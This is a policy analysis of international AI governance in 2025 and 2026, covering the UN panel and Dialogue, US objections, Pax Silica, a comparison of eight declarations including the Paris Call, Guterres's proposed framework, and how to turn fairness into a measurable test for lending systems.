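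The UN General Assembly created a two-part arrangement in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all 193 member states discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society.

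The Assembly deliberately gave both bodies little power. The panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase from climate science, where the UN's expert panel also describes problems without telling governments how to respond. The AI panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in its first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work of providing evidence.

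The Dialogue doesn't make decisions either. Its first session ended in July 2026, and in September the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a non-binding summary. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Dialogue has no mandate for sessions after that. CSIS notes that states kept military AI out of the Dialogue's remit.

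The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, argues that the Dialogue's main strength and main difficulty both come from including every country on formally equal terms. This gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the "lowest common denominator".

States also disagree about how much to trust experts. CSIS reports that many Western governments wanted an independent panel selected on merit, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. The resulting procedure was a compromise in which the secretary-general chose 40 names and the Assembly voted on whether to approve them as a single list.

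Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee. It said the nominee managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine couldn't vote against that nominee alone, so it abstained on all 40 experts.

### The American objection and the vote of 117 to 2

The General Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century.

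Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, he added that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was subject to bureaucracies. CSIS traces the policy to the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan says that international bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China's influence over these bodies is growing.

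The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote.

Other delegations replied to the American objection in different ways:

- Uruguay, speaking for the **Group of 77 and China**, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance.
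- Cyprus, speaking for the **European Union** and 15 other countries, called on the experts to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it considered essential to its legitimacy.
- **China** asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

So the 117 votes show wide agreement that the panel should exist, but much less agreement on its purpose. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A report that said little about training and a lot about dangerous models might please the EU but disappoint China.

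The sovereignty objection is weak against this panel, because the panel can't regulate anything and countries can ignore its report. The complaint about the UN's mandate is not much stronger. Article 13 of the Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social and cultural fields. Human rights are also one of the panel's seven areas of work, and the American representative herself listed them as a core mission.

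The American case is stronger if the worry is about what such bodies could lead to. Expert reports can become the basis for standards, and standards the basis for rules. In an assembly where each state has one vote, the Group of 77 has a majority, and the United States would often lose despite its lead in computing power. This gives Washington a reason to prefer other forums, but one that doesn't apply to the states in the majority.

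The United States could have formally opposed the panel earlier, when the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, but it did not ask for a vote. On the same day, it forced a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Within a month, the United States was rejecting global AI governance outright, so the August consensus did not mean American support.

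### Pax Silica

The United States cooperates with other governments on AI but prefers to choose its partners. Its main project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Members sign a non-binding declaration that encourages partnership on the "strategic stacks" of the supply chain, meaning the layers of materials, factories and computing that AI needs.

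Pax Silica is a selective but growing group. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Panama, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. More than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement instead of signing the declaration. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

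Washington also pays for much of the programme, which gives it strong influence over the agenda. In July, the State Department offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million from money that Congress had originally provided for chip policy. The grants will fund a system of digital credentials that show where a shipment came from and let trusted goods pass through customs faster. Panama's ports will try it first, and other members' ports will follow if it works.

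This is joint governance in the sense that governments decide together how to run something, but it is far from global. Chip exports from a country outside the group might be held longer at port, so some of the burden may fall on people whose governments had no say in designing the system.

The United States and China each favour the kind of forum where they expect to do well. The United States can offer chips, money and access to its market, which give it the most influence in a small club of states. China often sides with developing countries, and there are enough of them to matter most where each state has one vote. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. Either country's arguments may still be right, but a small state should be careful about treating them as a disinterested view of what is fair.

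### Do states need common values to govern AI together?

Countries can have common interests without common values, contrary to what China's foreign ministry believes. The Soviet-American missile agreement of 1972 is one example, and the eradication of smallpox is another. The Soviet Union proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease, and both superpowers supported the successful campaign during the Cold War without having to settle their other disagreements.

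Membership of the new AI bodies follows interests more closely than values. Pax Silica includes Japan and Germany as well as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have no political parties. WAICO includes democracies such as Brazil and South Africa as well as Cuba and Belarus. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It has minerals to sell and is short of AI expertise, so it has reason to join both.

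Ethiopia is a similar case. Its technology ministry explained the country's WAICO membership mainly as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also praised the goal of "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, as almost any government would.

Some researchers recommend deliberately building on such interests. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It argues for cooperating in one field at a time, so that practical results come first and governments don't have to agree on broad principles.

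The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that self-interested states can sustain cooperation if they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose two rival states decide every year whether to test their most powerful models before releasing them. If both test, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one tests, it gains 0, while the other pulls ahead and gains 5. In a single year, each state does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does.

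Now suppose that each state tests until the other cheats, and then never tests again. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. If a state always tests, it gets 3 every year, which is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). If it cheats, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Testing is at least as good whenever d is 1/2 or more. Two governments that care enough about the future can therefore keep the agreement even if they despise each other's political systems.

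But governments must be able to recognise cheating. Inspectors can check a rule such as "run these 200 tests and publish the scores". If the rule is "develop AI in a fair direction", each government may sincerely believe that it has complied and its rival hasn't. One then retaliates against a breach that the other doesn't think took place, and the agreement collapses. To prevent this, they need either a shared idea of fairness or a judge whom both accept.

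Setting priorities raises the same difficulty, even among countries on good terms. Indonesia and Lesotho are both founding members of WAICO. Indonesia has more tuberculosis patients than any country except India, while Lesotho, with little more than two million people, has one of the highest rates of the disease. If the Council can pay for only one X-ray programme, it can put it where there are the most patients or where each person's risk is highest. Both governments want less tuberculosis, but that shared interest doesn't determine where the programme should go. They could bargain, and Indonesia would probably win, but Lesotho could then reasonably ask what "fair" meant in the agreement it signed.

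Enforcement is harder still. Suppose officials from one member state learn image recognition in a WAICO course and use it to identify and arrest protesters. Other members could call this a breach of the people-centred principle, but the government could appeal to its sovereignty, as it could under the common values of humanity. If the Council then did nothing, it would in effect be making a value judgment that put sovereignty above the protesters.

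The UN bodies mostly avoid such judgments. The panel makes no recommendations, the Dialogue leaves out military uses, and nobody has to enforce a co-chairs' summary. This lets governments with very different values take part, but it also leaves the bodies with little authority over what any government does with AI.

A trusted procedure can partly replace common values, because states may accept a ruling they dislike if they expect to win other cases. The World Trade Organization worked this way for more than two decades, with an appeals body whose rulings bound rich and poor members alike. The United States then blocked new appointments to the body because it came to believe that the judges were exceeding their powers. Since December 2019, the body has had too few members to hear the appeals that losing states can still file.

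## What states have signed, refused and left out

Governments have signed many joint texts on AI since 2023, even though they have no common judge. The OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts all feature human rights prominently. The eight texts below came from other forums and differ much more in their values and in the actions they call for.

To compare the duties, suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that its newest model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and her managers want to release it anyway.

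| Text | Date and forum | Value language | Supporters | Refusals | Concrete duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023, first AI summit | "Human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI; human rights | 28 countries and the EU | None at the summit | Study risks together, meet again |
| US-led resolution | March 2024, General Assembly | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; human rights | All, by consensus | None | Stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law |
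| China-led resolution | July 2024, General Assembly | Inclusive, non-discriminatory access | All, by consensus | None | Help developing countries build capacity |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024, General Assembly | Benefit of humanity; human rights law | Adopted without a vote | Russia sought a late amendment | Create a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| Paris statement | February 2025, AI summit | Inclusive, sustainable, "human rights based" AI | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom | Share knowledge on jobs and energy use |
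| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026, AI summit | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | 88 countries and organisations | None prominent | None; every initiative is voluntary |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026, US-led summit | Trust, prosperity, economic security | 35 countries and regions | None reported | Favour growth in regulation, cooperate on supply chains |
| Paris Call | November 2026, meeting hosted by France | "Safe, secure, useful" AI | 9 governments at first, then 18 | US, China, Google and Meta did not sign | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, protect whistleblowers |

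The numbers of supporters are not quite comparable, because governments chose to join the New Delhi list, whereas the General Assembly adopts a text by consensus if nobody objects.

### What the General Assembly accepted in 2024

The governments at Bletchley Park were worried about discoveries like the engineer's. In their declaration, which both China and the United States signed, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. But they promised little beyond studying the risks, developing their own policies and meeting again, so the engineer could have shown her managers only a warning.

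The United States wrote the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law. This is fairly definite for a text that every member state accepted. The resolution is not legally binding, but a government that uses AI to pick out dissidents would find it hard to claim to have followed it.

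China's resolution, on capacity-building, came just over three months later. It calls for help for developing countries and an open, non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could cite against American limits on chip exports. The United States supported the resolution anyway, as China had supported the American one. Neither text mentions a trade-off between the two aims, so a government could endorse both without deciding whether to spend money on testing AI systems or on buying them.

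The Global Digital Compact covers the internet and data as well as AI. Russia proposed amending the larger agreement the Compact is attached to, adding language against UN intervention in domestic affairs. The UN General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. The Compact promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the UN has since set up both.

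Campaigners also use the Compact to keep human rights on the agenda. In *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Lara Castro (2026), speaking for the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales, asked the UN to keep the Dialogue grounded in paragraph 55 of the Compact, which she said anchors cooperation on AI governance in international human rights law.

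### Two refusals in Paris

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the focus of the AI summits had shifted from safety alone to "action", meaning the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Governments and companies had earlier agreed, according to TVC News, to use the Paris summit to define thresholds at which a risk would require international action, but the final statement contained none.

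The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for AI to be human-centric, ethical and based on human rights, and it mentioned gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. China signed it. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries among the signatories, while ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reported 60 countries and organisations.

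The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to American thinking. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector" (quoted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)) and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Paris statement did not regulate anything, so his warning works better as an objection to what such statements might lead to than to the statement itself. The administration probably also disliked some of the statement's wording about values, since it was removing diversity and inclusion programmes at home.

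A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the statement "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, TVC News reports. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* noted Britain's continued investment in AI safety and suggested, more charitably, that the refusal could be a defence of what the country had started at Bletchley Park.

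The agreements Britain signed later help somewhat in judging its explanation. In 2026, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is even less clear on governance and does not mention national security. If vagueness had been its only reason for refusing in Paris, Britain should have refused in New Delhi too. But later that year it also signed the Paris Call, which deals directly with cyberattacks and biological weapons. So Britain did want a more definite text, but it was willing to sign a vague one when refusing would have left it more isolated than it was in Paris, where the United States also refused.

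### "Welfare for all" in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's dialogue, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy, as SpaceDaily reports.

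The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which came out late the next day. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that China and Russia endorsed it too. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase that the drafters translate as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and adds that AI's promise "is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

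The United States could reject global AI governance and still sign the declaration without contradicting itself. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) prints the full text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful projects, a network of scientific institutions and several other initiatives. In General Assembly usage, taking note of something expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The signatories also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and promise to respect national sovereignty.

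The declaration also omits "climate" and "equity", words that Kratsios had attacked. It does not mention "human rights", and it uses "democratic" and "democratising" only about access to AI resources, not elections. Some news reports described the declaration in words it does not contain, so their readers would think that governments had agreed on more than they had. India's public broadcaster wrote that the benefits of AI must be "equitably shared" (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)), and Nolan described principles of "inclusive, human-centric" development with "ethical safeguards and transparency".

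The governments appear to have settled on this wording by 10 February, when a draft was circulated to EU delegations. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as A, B and C, but its substance is identical to that of the adopted text. The later changes corrected grammar and spelling, such as changing "In complimentarily with" to "In complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster".

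The draft is labelled "revised", so governments may already have bargained over substance. If a delegation removed a mention of human rights, it did so by 10 February. The declaration was already compatible with Kratsios's speech ten days before he gave it. The draft does not show which governments wanted what, and India, as host, may have preferred a text about access and development from the beginning.

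The declaration's opening phrase, chosen by India, comes from an Indian moral tradition. An older Buddhist version refers to the welfare and happiness of the many instead of all. Governments from other traditions accepted the phrase without apparent difficulty, perhaps because the declaration only calls it an inspiration. The phrase would not settle a practical conflict. If AI translation makes books cheaper for readers but puts translators out of work, a minister can't serve everyone's welfare equally, and the declaration does not rank their claims.

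On 21 February, News On AIR gave the number of endorsers as 88 "countries and international organisations". Some reports, including the headline of Bhavsar's article, shortened this to 88 countries, which is wrong if the EU is one of the 88, as Bhavsar's text indicates.

Companies made more definite promises at the summit than states did. In separate voluntary commitments, AI developers agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and might lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk, said that corridor discussions of child safety, national security and loss of control were more urgent than ever, but that these risks "didn’t make it to the official outcome".

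The declaration would not help the engineer with the dangerous model, because it recommends understanding "potential security aspects", and her managers could say they were already doing that.

### Silence about human rights in Geneva

At the UN's Global Dialogue five months later, governments made their own statements instead of negotiating a joint text. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared these statements. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The article concluded that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

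In its statement, the European Union put individuals' "dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being" at the centre of its approach. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) uses none of these words in that sense. The group calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asks for training, finance and technology transfer. But it also calls for human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law, all of which overlap with human rights.

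Two months earlier, on 13 May, the G77 had addressed human rights at a session where they were on the agenda, alongside safety and oversight. On "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights", the group said that countries must develop and use AI in line with international law. It ended its statement by hoping for AI that "respects human rights". In April, the G77 had also broadly supported the Dialogue's proposed themes, which included human rights, while asking for more attention to development and financing.

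Its answer in May was still a little evasive. "International law" includes both the human rights treaties a state has joined and the rule against interfering in other states' affairs, so a government could agree with the sentence and rely mainly on that rule.

Uruguay's delegation read out the G77 statement, which did not mention human rights, but mentioned them in Uruguay's own statement. A bloc as large as the G77 has to negotiate its joint statements and may drop any phrase that some members dislike. An omission is therefore some evidence of the group's shared priorities, but much weaker evidence of each member's views.

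Japan's silence is even weaker evidence of opposition. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has human rights in its title. It also belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 countries that promotes internet freedom. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, the coalition used the Geneva meeting to call for AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law". Japan may have thought that others would make the point, or preferred to use its few minutes for something else.

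The EU had itself endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that didn't mention human rights, and nobody concluded that it had given up on them. It would be inconsistent to treat the G77's silence as a rejection of human rights while treating the EU's as diplomacy.

A government's silence on human rights shows that it chose to spend its time on other subjects. If the G77 puts finance first whenever it speaks freely, negotiators should expect it to trade stronger language on rights for more money, or at least to ask for both. A better test of opposition is how a government responds when someone else proposes the language. Deleting "human rights" from a draft, or voting against it, is much stronger evidence of opposition than giving a speech about computing power.

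CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the protection of human rights and children among the recurring themes, although some delegations did not mention the subject. The summary also identifies four areas of emerging convergence. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, and that gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power determine who can benefit.

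EJIL: Talk!'s contributors think countries are most likely to make commitments on access to AI and their ability to set conditions for it. This is plausible because rich countries can offer poor ones something measurable, such as hours of computing time. The United States sent a working-level delegation to Geneva, and its representative emphasised adoption, growth and "liberty-preserving" uses of AI, according to the summary by Tanner and colleagues. Zambia and the United States could both support wider access, even if Zambia wanted free computing power and the United States wanted to sell it.

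### A text about growth and a text about control

Governments have also written narrower texts with chosen partners. In June 2026, the United States launched the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* alongside its Pax Silica summit. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens by affirming "trusted partnership" and "mutual prosperity and economic security". It also calls for "fair competition". Fairness is one of the six values on China's list, but Washington and Beijing would apply "fair competition" very differently to subsidised Chinese chips.

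The governments of 35 countries and regions signed the Pax Silica joint statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that they committed to regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, and cooperation on semiconductor supplies. They also agreed to explore jointly exporting packages of AI technology. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the policy as "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The engineer's managers could quote the statement in favour of releasing the model, though it doesn't require any government to allow the release.

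The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, is much closer to what she needs. In the version printed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, so her company would have to reveal the virus problem. They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, so she could go to the authorities if her managers refused to listen.

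Other parts of the Call are weaker. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They merely "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip the safeguards from open models, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring for new abilities. The Call sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Once her company had disclosed the problem, it could release the model without breaking any promise in the text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call for lacking teeth.

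The number of signatories varies by date and source. Stanciuc reported six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Dutch government's list has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it leaves out Sakana AI. On 23 November, French president Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Call's values are unlikely to explain this, since it refers to "shared interest and common responsibility" and never mentions human rights. China had signed the 2025 Paris statement, which did mention them. The Call's duties are a more likely obstacle for the companies and the United States, while China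 may also have objected to joining a text written by a small group led by Western countries.

Japan and Bahrain signed both the June statement and the Paris Call. The two texts are compatible in principle, since a country can prefer light regulation and still want companies to report dangerous models. But if reporting began to delay products, those governments would have to decide which text mattered more to them.

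### Does wider support mean vaguer values and weaker duties?

One would expect a text to say less as more governments sign it, because drafters have to satisfy each of them. The summit declarations fit this pattern well. The Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories and named both catastrophic harm and human rights. The Paris statement had about 60 and kept human rights but said little about catastrophe. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers and mentioned neither. The Paris Call also fits, with few signatories and the most definite duties.

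The General Assembly texts of 2024 show that wider support does not always weaken duties. All member states accepted a resolution that calls on governments to stop using AI that is incompatible with human rights law. That standard is more definite than anything in the June 2026 statement, which had only 35 signatories. The Global Digital Compact also had near-universal support, and it led to two working institutions.

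None of the eight texts is a treaty, but some with wide support are still more demanding than some with narrow support. The Assembly's members arguably conceded little, because its resolutions don't bind them and the panel can't make recommendations, but the same point applies to the other texts.

Another problem with the hypothesis is that vague values and weak duties do not always occur together. The American resolution has definite values but no enforcement. The Paris Call has few value words, but it is possible to check whether a company has built the shutdown mechanism it requires. New Delhi's declaration is the only one of the eight that is clearly vague on both values and duties. Removing contested values does not by itself produce stronger duties, and it did not bring the United States or China into the Paris Call.

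Timing could explain part of the pattern. The US administration that led the March 2024 resolution left office in January 2025, and its successor is much more hostile to international rules. The wording of the New Delhi text may therefore reflect the politics of 2026 more than the number of governments involved. Hosts also influence the wording because they write the first draft, and India wanted a summit about access. Eight texts are too few to separate these causes, and they are not a random sample.

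The Montreal Protocol of 1987, though not about AI, is the strongest example of an agreement that attracted wide support without vague wording. It sets numerical limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member state has ratified it. Parties restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. Manufacturers also developed substitutes, which no agreement can guarantee for AI.

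The hypothesis is a reasonable first guess about declarations that carry no reward for joining and no penalty for staying out. In those cases, drafters can attract reluctant governments only by asking less of them. A deliberately vague phrase like "shared by humanity" can win support without any incentive, but offers of money or market access could win support for something more definite.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

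On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks at a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He said it should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The list is practical and contains no general statement of human values. Governments could accept a measure such as independent testing for different reasons, including fear of pandemics or belief in individual rights.

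Reports differ on how much Guterres asked of member states. In the passage that allAfrica quotes, he asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) also gives the deadline. States that opened talks in October 2027 would have met the request to begin discussions but almost certainly missed the one-year deadline.

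Guterres repeated the call at the UN Security Council the next day. He spoke of "working toward" a framework and asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He compared AI companies to the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, whom the public trusts because governments hold them to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The comparison supports binding rules, since drug companies are required to have their medicines tested.

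Small states had their own reasons to support him. Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that they often have no say in the rules that affect them. According to allAfrica, when an interviewer asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should owe compensation if one of its agents breaks into a Barbadian bank's systems, and that Barbados needs a "kill switch" to block a company's models during an emergency. She wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale". That would give companies a definite duty, but Barbados is a small market, and a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there.

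In a video message, Macron proposed giving such conditions more force by requiring companies to accept the Paris Call's principles before gaining access to markets. If the EU did this, Google and Meta would have a strong commercial reason to accept what they had declined to sign two weeks earlier. The arrangement would resemble the ozone treaty's trade rules, but other governments might say it imposes European values.

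According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the leaders of Finland and Norway. Mottley reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. In their joint text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed regional pools of computer chips that several countries would share. Like the General Assembly in 2024, the summit supported the demands for both safety and access.

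Industry leaders disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Microsoft's president Brad Smith told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. The article contrasts Guterres's call for independent oversight with Donald Trump's September agreement with AI executives, which relies mainly on self-regulation.

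The reports from Bridgetown include no reply from the United States or China. Kratsios rejected global governance in February, so American support would require a change of policy. China favours the UN as a forum, but independent oversight would require it to let outsiders examine Chinese models, which is harder to reconcile with its emphasis on sovereignty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, nearly eleven months before his deadline.

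## Turning value words into duties and tests

A bank could read every text that governments have signed since 2023 without finding out whether its lending software is fair. Getting from the word "fair" to an answer takes **operationalisation**, which means turning a value word into a duty, a procedure or a measurable test. Suppose the bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse loans, and a farmer suspects that it treats people from the countryside worse than people from the city. A regulator who wanted to find out would have to take five steps:

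1. **Choose an interpretation.** "Fair" could mean that the system ignores where people live, that it approves the same share of each group, or that equally reliable borrowers have the same chance.
2. **Name who owes what to whom.** The duty could fall on the bank or on the firm that built the system. The regulator decides that the bank owes every applicant equal treatment.
3. **Pick an indicator.** The bank must report the share of applicants it approves from each group.
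4. **Set a threshold.** The lower share must be at least four-fifths of the higher one, a rule of thumb from American guidelines on hiring.
5. **Assign a checker and a consequence.** A banking supervisor tests the system every year and can suspend it.

The later steps contain value judgments too, even though they look technical. Under the four-fifths rule, for example, the bank could approve 50% of city applicants and only 40% of country applicants and still pass, and somebody has to decide that this gap is acceptable.

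### Two fairness measures with opposite verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people apply from the city and 1,000 from the countryside. If they all got loans, 600 of the city applicants and 400 of the country applicants would repay. The bank is choosing between two systems, and the regulator is considering two measures of fairness, with the four-fifths threshold for each:

| System and measure | City | Countryside | Lower ÷ higher | Verdict |
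|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: share of all applicants approved | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.72 | Fails |
| System 1: share of reliable borrowers approved | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 1.00 | Passes |
| System 2: share of all applicants approved | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 | Passes |
| System 2: share of reliable borrowers approved | 450 of 600 (75%) | 380 of 400 (95%) | 0.79 | Fails |

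The conflict would arise even with careful programming. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of reliable borrowers that the system approves, and f the share of unreliable borrowers that it approves. The group's approval rate is then tp + f(1 − p). If t and f are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in p. For System 1, that is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16, the gap between 58% and 42%. The gap disappears only if both groups would repay at the same rate or if t equals f, in which case the system is no better than chance at telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones.

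A defender of System 1 can say that a farmer who would repay has the same chance of getting a loan as a shopkeeper who would repay. A defender of System 2 can answer that farmers default more often partly because banks neglected the countryside for decades, and that giving equal chances only to people who would repay preserves the effects of that neglect. But System 2 also lends to 120 country people who will default, and some of them may lose their land.

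The bank can calculate the first measure from its own records, but it can only estimate the second because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator may therefore end up using the first, even if it captures fairness less well.

### UNESCO's readiness and impact assessments

UNESCO has built two tools to carry out its 2021 Recommendation. For one of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a government and outside experts answer questions about the country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy and infrastructure, and then hold a national consultation. In November 2025, UNESCO (2025) counted more than 70 countries where this was under way, a figure that includes unfinished assessments.

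The completed assessments found specific problems. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in urban areas. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. Chile had no policy on AI and the environment, and its ministries shared data badly.

Chile also has the clearest claim that the assessment changed its policy. It was the first country to finish the assessment and publish its report, according to the regional site indicelatam.cl. The government then used UNESCO's recommendations in an update of the national AI policy and an AI bill that it presented in May 2024. The Laotian government announced that its AI strategy would draw on the findings, and the technology minister called the assessment "our strategic compass" (AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national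 AI strategy*). Both governments were already planning a policy, so the assessment probably affected the content of those policies more than the decision to write them.

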